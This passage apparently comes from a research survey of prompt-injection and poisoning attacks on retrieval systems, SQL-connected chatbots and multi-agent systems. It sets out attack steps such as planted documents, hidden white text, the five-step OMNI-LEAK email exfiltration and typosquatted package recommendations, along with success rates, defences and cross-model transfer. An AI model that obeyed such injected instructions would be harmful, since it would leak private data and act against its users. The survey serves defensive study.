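False passages are also harder for people to spot. Three annotators rated the documents' fluency from 1 to 5, and the commands averaged 1.23 while the false passages averaged 4.53. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) extends this approach with a single fluent document per question that argues for the wrong answer and contains no command. The paper reports that the attack withstands a defence that rewrites retrieved passages before the model reads them. Rewriting can break up the wording of a command, but a faithful paraphrase preserves the false argument.

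### Poisoning and model size

Song and colleagues then repeated their tests on R1 distillations with 1.5B, 7B and 32B parameters. Every attack succeeded less often on the larger models, whereas extraction from Llama 2 had succeeded more often as model size increased.

The two results are compatible because the attacks require different things of the model. To copy a passage on request, the model has to be able to do it and comply, and nothing else in the input conflicts with the request. To accept a false answer, it has to favor the planted passage over the other passages and what it learned in training. A larger model usually knows more and can compare sources better, so it has more grounds for rejecting the false answer.

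That advantage may depend on having true passages to compare with the false ones. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran PoisonedRAG against eight models on three sets of questions, planting five documents per question and showing the model five passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, about 4.8 of the five passages were poisoned on average, and size gave no visible protection. The attack succeeded 92% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 91% against Llama 3.3 70B. Against OpenAI's open-weight models, it succeeded 80% of the time at 20B and 88% at 120B, the opposite direction from the R1 distillations.

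The share of retrieved passages that an attacker controls may matter more than the choice of model. A planted document has to compete with many others when the collection contains many correct answers to a question, but if the question is obscure, five planted documents may be the only ones on the subject.

### Attacks tuned to one retriever

An outside attacker rarely knows which retriever a company uses, so a planted document has to transfer between retrievers as well as between language models. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, measured this transfer on assistants that look up programming manuals before writing code. Their planted manuals recommended packages with names close to those of popular ones, such as "pandas_v2" for pandas, so that a developer might install the attacker's version.

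Each manual contained one sequence of characters to raise its search ranking and another, written as a helpful comment, to get the model to import the attacker's package. The researchers tuned the ranking sequence on GTE, a public retriever, then tried the same manuals with three others. The table gives the average number of poisoned passages in the top ten results, followed by the share of test questions for which GPT-4o-mini's code imported the package.

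| Package imitated | GTE (used for tuning) | MPNet | BGE | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 6.87; 36.0% | 3.33; 30.2% | 1.74; 1.2% | 2.51; 15.1% |
| scipy | 5.35; 23.5% | 2.47; 0% | 2.35; 17.6% | 1.65; 0% |
| scikit-learn | 7.39; 45.2% | 3.45; 12.9% | 2.61; 0% | 2.97; 0% |

Changing the retriever cut the number of poisoned passages by more than half in every case. Attack success also fell, but less consistently. The pandas attack lost little success on MPNet. The scipy attack failed on MPNet but kept most of its success on BGE, with about the same number of poisoned passages on both. The scipy success rates all match multiples of 1/17, which suggests the test had 17 questions. If so, one answer changes the rate by about six percentage points.

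The language model made at least as much difference. With GTE as the retriever, an average of 7.42 of the top ten passages for matplotlib, a package for drawing charts, were poisoned, whichever model read them. GPT-4o-mini recommended the attacker's package for 67.7% of questions, while GPT-4o did so for 9.7%.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues found a similar limit in extraction attacks. They tried every combination of three retrievers for building the attack and three for the system under attack. DGEA, which assembles its queries token by token to match a chosen embedding, did well only when the two retrievers were the same. IKEA and another attack that writes its queries in ordinary language did about as well when the retrievers differed. A string tuned to one retriever exploits quirks that another may not share, but retrievers process ordinary sentences in much the same way.

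Switching to an unusual retriever would therefore weaken attacks tuned to common ones, but it would do little against a plausible malicious document on the right topic. Keeping the retriever secret also gives little protection, because many systems use one of a few public retrievers and an attacker can tune against each.

### Altering the question as well

PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know in advance what the victim will ask. Wang and colleagues removed that requirement by combining poisoning with injection. The attacker plants documents about a question they choose, then adds a short command to whatever the user types. The command makes the search more likely to return the planted documents and instructs the model to answer the attacker's question.

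The combination succeeded 89% to 100% of the time across the eight models, compared with 77% to 100% for PoisonedRAG alone. The largest gain on Natural Questions was 16 points, for the 20B OpenAI model.

On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, poisoned passages made up 83.6% of what the model read under the combined attack, compared with 88.4% under PoisonedRAG. The combined attack's success rate was still 5 to 12 points higher on every model, so the gain must have come after retrieval. Some of it may be due to an easier target, since the combined attack used one fixed wrong answer per data set, while PoisonedRAG needed a new one for every question.

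The attacker also needs unusual access, such as a compromised browser plug-in or server, to change every user's question in transit. Someone with that access may be able to change the answers directly. Users might notice that the answers don't match their questions. The experiment is better evidence that the two steps can reinforce each other than of what most attackers will do.

### The same 18 models, attacked two ways

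*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared direct injection with a planted document on the same 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran an agent with access to a command line, and the attacker tried to make it install malware. In the direct test, the attacker typed the malicious prompt. In the retrieval test, an innocent user asked a normal question, and a document contained the malicious prompt in tiny white text on a white background.

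Direct injection compromised 17 of the 18 models (94.4%), and the planted document compromised 15 (83.3%). These percentages are shares of models, not attack success rates. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts per model in each test and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked, so a model that installed the malware once in six attempts counts the same as one that did so every time. The most effective single prompt in the retrieval test succeeded against 77.8% of the models.

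The typed prompt worked on 94.4% of models and the one planted in a retrieved document on 83.3%. The difference comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which resisted only the planted prompt. Llama 4 resisted both. If the two routes were equally dangerous, two models that responded differently to them would both resist the same route half the time, so the comparison can't show that retrieval is safer.

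Retrieval was also easier than it would be in practice. Lupinacci and colleagues wanted to test the models, so they put the whole malicious prompt in one passage, alongside normal text that helped the search find it. The 83.3% therefore describes what happens after the search has found that passage. Every compromised agent in the retrieval test still answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no sign that anything was wrong.

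Too few models have known sizes to establish whether larger models resist the attack better. The planted document compromised all four open models below 70B and one of the three at 70B or above, which suggests an advantage for larger models. It also compromised 10 of the 11 closed models, whose sizes are unknown.

### Data leaving through web search

When an agent can search both a company's files and the web, an attacker can plant instructions in a web page and receive the company's data through the agent's web requests. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a tool for fetching web pages and a knowledge base containing a secret about a fictional project. A user asked it to summarise a blog post, and hidden text in the post told it to look up the secret and request a web address that contained it. The request itself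 delivered the secret to the attacker's server, so the attack needed no email or reply.

One experiment tested 1,068 versions of text hidden in a malicious web page on each of 28 models. The success rate ranged from 0% for six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, to 72.4% for xAI's Grok 4. The next highest rate was 29.1%. The experiment sent the agent straight to the page, so these rates measure only how often the attack worked once the agent reached it. A real attacker would also have to get the page to rank well in a web search.

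The averages understate the risk from a well-chosen injection. Each set of 1,068 combines 89 injection templates with 12 treatments, one of which leaves the template unchanged. Most of the others disguise it, for instance by translating it into Hindi or writing it in binary, and no model acted on the binary versions. An attacker would drop the treatments that fail. Repeating an attempt could raise the risk further, and Rall and colleagues ran each version only once.

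Rall and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's number of parameters and the success rate of attacks against it. Within the same family, the larger model was more robust in Hermes 4 (6.0% at 70B, 0.1% at 405B), OpenAI's open-weight models (1.0% at 20B, 0% at 120B) and Llama 4 (14.8% for Scout, 10.1% for the larger Maverick). In Qwen3, the larger model was less robust (8.2% at 32B, 28.3% at 235B). Rall and colleagues think that developers' safeguards matter more than size, and they credit OpenAI's low rates to training on the instruction hierarchy. The 0.1% for Hermes 4 405B is one success in 1,068 attempts, and that attempt delivered the secret.

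## What changes when the model can query a database?

In a RAG system, a separate retriever chooses what the model reads. A model connected to a database writes its own queries, and the surrounding software usually runs them as written. The model can then access any record its database account can, and it may also be able to change or delete records.

### From question to query and back

When an employee of the travel agency asks which customers fly to Lisbon on Friday, the software sends the model the question and a list of the database's tables and columns. The model writes an SQL query, the software runs it, and the model turns the resulting rows into an answer in English. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such assistants, offers two versions. An "SQL chain" runs one query per question, while an "SQL agent" can run several, choosing each one after it gets the previous result.

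An attacker can use a direct injection to get the model to write a forbidden query, or an indirect injection, which hides instructions in a database field that the model reads when an honest employee's query returns that row.

### Seven attacks on a job board

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) tried both routes on a job-listings site with a LangChain chatbot. The study first appeared in 2023 and mainly targeted OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table, so only the model could stop an attack. The researchers repeated each attack 30 times.

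LangChain's standard prompt contained no restrictions, and the chatbot deleted a table, changed a user's phone number and listed all the users' details on request. The researchers then added restrictions. When the prompt banned changes to the data, the model refused a blunt request to disregard the ban, but it complied when the attacker pasted in a fake record showing that the same command had already run. When the prompt banned reading other users' data, the attacker got another user's email address by claiming to be that user. The three direct attacks on the unrestricted prompt and the two that got around the restrictions all worked in every attempt.

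The two indirect attacks hid text in a job description. One made the chatbot tell job-seekers that there were no jobs, and it worked every time on the SQL chain and 60% of the time on the SQL agent. The other made the chatbot replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which would let the attacker take over the account, and then answer the original question as if nothing had happened. This attack takes more than one query, so it can't work on a chain, but it succeeded every time on the agent, which can run several.

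Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models of the time. They left Guanaco 65B and Tulu 30B out of the agent tests because these models called tools that didn't exist or put queries in the wrong place. Every attack on the restricted prompts worked against Vicuna 33B, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 70B, while GPT-4 resisted only the one that changed an email address. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 70B were not skilled enough to hide that change, and either mentioned it in their answers or repeated the update endlessly.

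GPT-4 needed the most elaborate injections. Such text often confused the weaker models, so the researchers had to write simpler injections for most of them.

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, the published version of the study, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) also found vulnerabilities in all five real applications they tested. Their *Words Become SQL* (2025) breaks those results down by model. In one application, the indirect attack with several queries succeeded against GPT-4 and failed against GPT-3.5, the reverse of the result on the job board. They found GPT-4 harder to attack overall but call this "incidental" because a determined attacker still got through.

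### Old attacks on newer models

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) revisits classic web vulnerabilities that attackers can now reach through a language model. The paper describes the route to a database but tests a related attack, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders can't reach. The chatbot in the test answered questions about concerts by fetching web addresses. An administrative interface on the same machine accepted only local requests, so the attacker had to get the model to fetch one of the interface's addresses.

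The researchers ran ten trials of each attack on seven models in April 2026. All four direct attacks succeeded every time against Llama 3.3 70B and never against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. The models in between were not consistently more likely to refuse more harmful requests. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b never handed over user records but carried out an unauthorised change, such as deleting a user, in all ten trials. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused to probe the server's ports but also made the unauthorised change every time.

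A system prompt listing the permitted addresses stopped the direct attacks on every model but was less reliable against an instruction hidden in a concert review. With the list, the hidden instruction's successes fell from five in ten trials to none against gpt-oss-120b, but rose from six to ten against Llama. The list may not have caused that rise, because the researchers also strengthened the hidden text with a claim that the list had been extended.

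The absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 is limited evidence of resistance. Even if ten independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 26%. These trials were not independent, since they ran one after another in a single conversation, and Claude's refusals grew shorter as the prompt repeated. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also found that simple commands of the kind that worked in 2023 no longer fooled the newer models, but they did not try to develop better ones.

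### Agents that analyse data

In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that query a database, run code and write reports. They wrote 350 attacks, 25 for each of 14 techniques, and ran them on four open-source systems and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. The attacks tried to hijack the agent, mislead it into reporting a false figure, or waste computing resources.

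They then put four different models into one of the open-source systems, DB-GPT. In one technique, an attacker plants SQL in a table cell and the agent copies it into its next query. This succeeded in 48% of cases against GPT-5.2, 44% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24% against both Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2. But averaged over all 14 techniques, DeepSeek was the easiest to attack, with a success rate of 36%, compared with 17% to 18% for the other three. With only 25 cases per technique, the gap between 48% and 24% could be chance. A buyer who chose DeepSeek over GPT-5.2 based on that technique alone would probably be making a mistake.

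Another open-source system, DataInterpreter, looked the safest of the four, but mainly because it often failed to connect to the database, an example of the "security by incompetence" seen in web agents. The hijacking attacks that worked did more damage. In 9.3% of all hijacking cases, the effects reached the host machine, the network or files outside the agent's workspace, the highest share of any system. Attackers hijacked DB-GPT more often, in 41% of cases, but none of those attacks had effects outside its workspace, because DB-GPT runs its code in an isolated container.

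The commercial systems also resisted some attacks better than others. Databricks blocked every attempt to plant SQL and nearly all other hijacks. But when the attacker planted a false document that contradicted the database, the Databricks agent reported a figure within 10% of the attacker's target in 80% of cases, and BigQuery did so in 84%. As in RAG systems, an agent that ignores planted commands may still rely on false information in a planted document.

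### OMNI-LEAK

Many of these attacks work because the agent's database account has too many permissions. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) tested a system with proper access controls. A coordinating agent takes the user's request and delegates work to a database agent and an email agent. The database has a public table of employees and a private one with their Social Security numbers. When an ordinary user is logged in, the database agent can't read the private table or even learn that it exists, so an unprivileged attacker can't get the private data through direct injection.

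The attacker instead hides an instruction in a public field, the department name, and waits. The attack then has five steps:

1. A privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department an employee works in.
2. The database agent reads the hidden instruction along with the answer.
3. It queries the private table, which this user's privileges allow.
4. It passes the numbers to the coordinator with a request to email them.
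5. The coordinator forwards the request to the email agent, which sends the numbers to the attacker.

The access control works as designed. It confirms that the logged-in user is entitled to the data, but it cannot check who wrote the instruction.

Naik and colleagues ran the attack 3,000 times on each of five models from 2025. They used ten injections, each in two versions, with five user questions, three database sizes and ten repeats. One version contained the exact query for the private table, which requires knowing how the database is organised, and the other described the data in plain words. An attack counted only if the exact numbers reached the attacker's address. For each model they report the expected number of user queries before an attack succeeds:

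E = total runs / successful runs, rounded up.

E is the inverse of the attack success rate per attempt. If each query leaks the data with probability p, the first leak takes 1/p queries on average, so a lower E means a more vulnerable model. The table gives E for databases with 5, 20 and 100 rows per table, based on 500 runs each. A dash means no attack succeeded.

| Model | Attacker knows the exact query | Attacker does not |
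|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, –, – | –, –, – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | –, –, – | –, –, – |

At least one attack succeeded against every model except Claude Sonnet 4, though o4-mini was compromised only once. Database size made no consistent difference. Naik and colleagues say that hiding the database's structure made no consistent difference either, but it doubled or tripled the expected wait for a successful attack on GPT-4.1. (The appendix gives 13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1 mini on the largest database, which changes little.) GPT-4.1 was harder to attack than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but five models are too few to show a trend with capability.

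E is an average, so a leak can take more than E queries. If E is 20, the chance of a leak within 20 queries is about 64%. E also averages over injections that vary widely in quality. If one injection in ten always worked and the rest never did, E would be 10, though the good one would work on the first query. With GPT-4.1 on the largest database, when the attacker didn't know the exact query, E was 56 overall but 10 for the single injection that combined several kinds of persuasion. An attacker who knew which injection was best would need far fewer queries on average than the overall E.

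Other features of the test mean that a real attacker would wait longer for a leak. All five questions were about departments, so that the queries would retrieve the field with the hidden text, and every run had a privileged user. Naik and colleagues calculate that a leak in one query out of 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days, assuming that each person makes one query per day and that every query comes from a privileged user and retrieves the poisoned field. GPT-4.1 also answered only 62% to 78% of the users' questions correctly under attack, compared with at least 92% normally, so someone might notice a problem before a leak occurs.

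### The models that were not tested

Naik and colleagues also tried Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but dropped them because they couldn't handle simple user questions, let alone carry out an attack. That was sensible, since nobody would deploy an assistant that can't answer its users, but it means the results describe only models above a minimum level of competence.

Had the two models stayed in the study, they would probably have leaked little or nothing and looked as secure as Claude Sonnet 4. Attack success would then have appeared to rise with capability from these two to GPT-4.1 mini, then fall towards Claude Sonnet 4. Leaving them out removes the rise. Both results are valid, but a reader comparing studies of capability and attack success needs to know the minimum capability each study required. Pedro and colleagues dropped Guanaco and Tulu from their agent tests for the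 same reason, while Wang and colleagues kept DataInterpreter and explained its low scores.

### Where Claude Sonnet 4 failed

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack when the data had to leave by email, but not in two other set-ups that had no email agent. There, the hidden text told the database agent to copy the private data into the public table, where the attacker could read it. When the text contained the exact query, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the data with an E between 9 and 15 and was about as vulnerable as GPT-4.1. Without the exact query, E was between 78 and 500 when a coordinator was present, and no attack succeeded when the user spoke directly to the database agent.

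The injections were worded almost identically in the two versions. In logs from the email version, the model called the hidden text suspicious and ignored it. In one log from the copying version, it treated the text as a real obstacle to its task. Naik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had trained the model to spot phishing, where a suspicious email address is a familiar sign, but they didn't test this.

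In a mixed system with Claude Sonnet 4 as coordinator and GPT-4.1 mini as the database and email agents, E was between 6 and 16, not much better than with GPT-4.1 mini in every role. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the hidden instruction when it passed it on, so the coordinator never received the wording that might have helped it detect the attack. With the roles reversed, E was at least 84, and in most conditions no attack succeeded. A company that can afford only one robust model should therefore use it for the agent that reads untrusted text first.

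### Protections that don't depend on the model

Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on a bookshop's chatbot, using the seven attacks from the job board.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Deleting tables and changing records, including through hidden text | The model can still read everything the account can |
| Rewriting each query to cover only the current user's rows | Reading other users' data | Doesn't stop false answers or changes to data |
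| Loading the user's own data into the prompt in advance | Reading other users' data | Long prompts cost more and may not fit |
| A second model that screens query results | Both indirect attacks | Attackers can inject the second model too |

The first two defenses work no matter what query an attacker gets the model to write. With a read-only account, the database rejects any command to delete a table. Query rewriting replaces the users table with a smaller one that holds only the current user's rows, so a query for everyone's email address returns only that user's address. The rewriting added about 2 milliseconds per query, compared with about 0.4 seconds for the second model. Some databases can enforce row permissions like these themselves.

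These protections depend on the database having the right user's identity. Wang and colleagues note that many data agents connect through one shared account with broad access. The database then can't apply each person's permissions, and anyone who can question the agent may be able to read whatever that account can. Read-only access also doesn't limit how much computation a query uses. On LAMBDA, another of the open-source systems, attacks that induced computationally heavy queries took on average 46 times as long as normal work.

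A developer can go further and write all the queries in advance, leaving the model only to choose one and fill in the values. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, note that developers must then predict every question users will need to ask. Fixed queries also need their own permission checks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a real shop chatbot that looked up orders by number without checking who was asking. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an outsider could collect other customers' email and postal addresses. Checking that the order belonged to the person asking would have prevented this, however easily the model could be tricked.

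A read-only database account would stop the version of OMNI-LEAK that worked on Claude Sonnet 4, which copies data into the public table. It would not stop the email version, which only reads the database. Row permissions wouldn't stop the email version either, because the privileged user is allowed to see every row that leaks. A rule in the email software that allowed messages only to company addresses would have stopped the email version on all five models.

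Summers and colleagues propose having the database control how data flows. Their system, FlowGuard, can mark text written by users or agents as unchecked and drop any result that depends on it. That would have kept the poisoned department name away from the model. It would also hide legitimate text, such as a customer's special requests, until a person or program had checked it, and the protection depends on how reliable that check is.

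Some leaks get past even these controls because no single query breaks a rule. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total without the North region, where only one taxpayer lives. Subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's tax. FlowGuard can drop results that cover fewer than three people, but both totals could cover thousands, so the rule would let them through. To catch the leak, the software would have to track what each user has already learned.

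## Does an attack that works on one model or task work on another?

Most of the attacks in the earlier sections were tested on one model doing one job. The travel agency probably uses a different model for a different job, perhaps a model that nobody has publicly attacked. How much those attacks threaten the agency depends on how well they transfer.

### How to read a transfer matrix

To measure transfer between models, researchers collect successful attacks against each of several models, then run every attack on every model. They record the results in a transfer matrix, where each row is a source model, each column is a target model, and each cell gives the transfer rate for that pair. The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same model, give the baseline rates.

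A single transfer rate is hard to interpret. If 40% of the attacks found on model A also work on model B, A's attacks may be unusually strong, or B may be vulnerable to almost any attack. Comparing this rate with the rates at which attacks found on other models work on B helps tell these explanations apart.

Schulhoff and colleagues ran an early test of transfer with prompts from the 2023 HackAPrompt contest. They took a sample of successful prompts written for GPT-3, ChatGPT and Flan-T5-XXL and ran them on those three models and on Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4. Many prompts worked on other models, but the pattern was irregular. Prompts written for GPT-3 worked on GPT-4 more often than prompts written for ChatGPT did, possibly because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 against the tricks people were already using on ChatGPT.

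The ChatGPT prompts did badly even on ChatGPT, because OpenAI had updated the model between the contest and the rerun. The ChatGPT-to-ChatGPT result therefore measures transfer to a model's successor, which is closer to what an attacker faces a few months after finding an attack. Almost 10% of the successful prompts against Flan-T5-XXL also failed on the rerun, although that model had not changed because the researchers ran their own copy. All of those failures came from a challenge that put a new secret key in the prompt on every run.

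### Attacks found on robust models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports what happened when attacks found on each model in the Agent Red Teaming competition were run against the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also broke many of the less robust ones. Attacks found on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred best, while o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were broken most often by attacks found on other models. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and so did GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, despite their large difference in size.

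They also made a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks, with up to five for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran it on 19 models. One attack per scenario broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attacks per scenario broke nearly all the scenarios on most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition. In the spring of 2025, an attacker with a stock of old attacks could therefore break a new model without studying it.

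Dziemian and colleagues produced the most detailed matrix, from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The 2,679 attacks that they replayed include up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and the fifteen targets were the 13 competition models, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without thinking. (Four models that cannot read images got only 2,449 of the attacks.)

| Source model | Attacks replayed | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
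|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 | 163, 109, 182 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, but attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while cruder attacks work on a vulnerable model and others like it.

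However, Opus 4.5's resistance to nearly all attacks mostly explains why none of Qwen's worked on it. Across the whole set, 53% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus. That 2.5% is about 67 successes, and at least 22 of them must be reruns of the 44 attacks found on Opus itself. Excluding those, at most 1.7% of the attacks found on other models worked on Opus.

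Attacks developed against Opus worked on other robust models more often than the average attack did. On Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the whole set succeeded, compared with at least 44% of the attacks developed against Opus. Nobody had attacked Gemini 3 Pro in the competition, so that gap can't come from contestants adapting their Opus attacks to it.

### A worked example: GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1

Simple arithmetic can produce most of the gap between the two directions of transfer, even though the gap looks like a finding about robust models. The clearest data come from Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025). *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested six models from 2025 as web agents on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. It paired each of 18 ordinary tasks, such as looking up a calendar event, with each of 35 injections, for 630 test cases.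 Each injection sat in text that an ordinary user of the site could edit, and combined one of seven persuasion principles, such as an appeal to authority, with one of five techniques for manipulating models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link.

Every model faced the same 630 cases, so this matrix compares results on one fixed set instead of replaying attacks that contestants had tuned to a particular model. GPT-5 clicked in 80 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 273, and both clicked in 71. The transfer rates are

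GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1: 71 / 80 = 88.8%

DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5: 71 / 273 = 26.0%.

The two fractions have the same numerator. Whatever the overlap is, one rate must be 273/80, or about 3.4, times the other. Suppose the two models' weaknesses had nothing to do with each other. The expected number of shared cases would then be

630 × (80/630) × (273/630) ≈ 35,

and the transfer rates would be about 43% and 13%. The first would still be 3.4 times the second. Unequal totals alone produce the asymmetry, so it is not evidence that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses.

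Seventy-one cases were dangerous for both models, about twice as many as chance would give.

Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks that succeed on more robust models transfer better to other models. Llama 4 Maverick's results suggest that a low attack success rate is enough, even when it may partly reflect weak capability. Llama completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, the fewest of the six models, compared with 89% for GPT-5. Attacks on it succeeded only 17% of the time, probably in part because it so often failed to make progress on a task. Yet on average, about 70% of the attacks that worked on Llama also worked on any given other model, slightly more than for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (69%) and second only to GPT-5 (82.5%).

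The paper's practical advice mostly still holds after this correction. An attacker who gets one attempt against an unknown agent does better with a case that worked on GPT-5 than with one that worked on DeepSeek-R1, because the average transfer rate is 82.5% for GPT-5 cases and 39.1% for DeepSeek-R1 cases. But this advantage comes from choosing cases that few models resist, and any model that rarely clicks would help to find them.

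### Are weaknesses nested?

If attacks differed only in strength and models only in how strong an attack they could withstand, every attack that broke a robust model would also break all the less robust ones. Korgul and colleagues describe the cases that worked on GPT-5 as roughly a subset of those that worked on the weaker models. Their published rates can be used to test how closely each pair of models fits this pattern.

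The last column of the table shows the actual overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means the overlap expected by chance if the weaknesses were unrelated, and 1 means full nesting, where the overlap equals the smaller of the two totals.

| Pair of models | Cases in which each clicked | Both clicked | Expected by chance | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 80 and 128 | 72 | 16 | 0.87 |
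| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 80 and 273 | 71 | 35 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 | 128 and 273 | 107 | 55 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick | 80 and 104 | 59 | 13 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 171 and 192 | 115 | 52 | 0.53 |

Nearly all the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on Claude and DeepSeek. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B were vulnerable to similar numbers of attacks, but with less overlap. Of these two models, 56 attacks worked only on GPT-OSS and 77 only on Gemini. The kind of persuasion that worked best also varied across the six models. For instance, GPT-5 was most vulnerable to claims that other people had already complied, while DeepSeek-R1 was most vulnerable to appeals to authority. A single scale of robustness therefore describes these models only roughly.

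The true nesting may be somewhat closer than the table suggests, because the researchers ran the full set only once. An attack that succeeds on one run may fail on the next, which reduces the measured overlap even between models with identical weaknesses. Three runs on a sample of 120 cases gave overall attack success rates within three percentage points of each other, but these rates don't show how many individual cases changed.

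Both models' tendency to click buttons explains some of the overlap. Buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 clicks and 191 of DeepSeek's 273. If about half of the 630 cases used buttons, as the design implies, two models that shared only this tendency would overlap on about 47 cases, compared with the 35 expected by chance. The observed overlap was 71, so buttons account for about a third of the excess.

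Other features of the page probably explain more of the overlap. In a separate test of three open models on the copy of LinkedIn, injections in a profile's "About" section succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 4% in a random post on the main feed. An agent asked about a person's work permit has good reason to read the profile closely, whichever model it runs on. To the extent that the overlap comes from such placements, a website could reduce the risk for every agent, for example by not letting users put working buttons in their profiles.

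### What distorts the competition matrix

The Arena's matrix covers more models and much better attacks than TRAP, but the way the attacks reached it affects almost every cell.

Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from Opus 4.5, so a measured transfer rate of 44% is consistent with a true rate from about 30% to 59%. Contestants also broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If every model is easy to break in those scenarios, the scenarios account for part of the attacks' success on other models. Comparing Opus's attacks with other models' attacks on the same 13 scenarios would separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues don't report that comparison.

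The averages also depend on which models the attacks came from. Seven of the more vulnerable models supplied 1,888 of the attacks (70%) because contestants had broken them more often. A target's average success rate therefore mostly reflects attacks that had worked on vulnerable models. A set with equal numbers of attacks from each source model would probably give higher rates for the robust targets.

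Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on each attack's source model. They ran each attack once per model, so a failure can mean either that the attack doesn't work on that model or that it works only some of the time. At least half of the 44 Opus attacks worked again on Opus, so they were not mostly lucky successes.

Contestants could also see which strategies worked on one model and adapt them for others, which Dziemian and colleagues warn may inflate the measured transfer. If one skilled person reused a trick against five models, it appears in the matrix under five source models, as if contestants had independently found a weakness the models share. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few people's habits could affect many cells.

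Replaying a recorded conversation can also distort results, because the turns before the injection may contain tool calls and phrasing from a different model that the target would never have produced. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns of this in a newer test, where Gray Swan's attacker Shade injected text into 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing results across models.

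### From one setting to another

In the Arena, contestants succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that used tools such as email and shopping, 3.13% against agents that operated a screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. These gaps are too large to be chance given the hundreds of thousands of attempts, but they don't measure transfer, because contestants wrote different attacks for each setting.

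The differences may partly come from how the organisers built the scenarios. They based the coding conversations on transcripts of real coding agents, while a language model simulated some of the results in the tool-use scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding conversations look more like the data in developers' safety training. Most models were easiest to attack when using tools, but attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more often when it operated a screen (1.1% of attempts) than when it used tools (0.6%). The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

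The organisers had language models label the attempts and reduce the labels to 27 strategies, such as faking an error message or claiming to be an administrator. Each attempt used about four. Only one strategy, hiding a harmful command in a chain of harmless ones, was among the three most successful in more than one setting. The small overlap makes sense because attackers usually want a coding agent to run a command, but may want a shopping agent to make a purchase.

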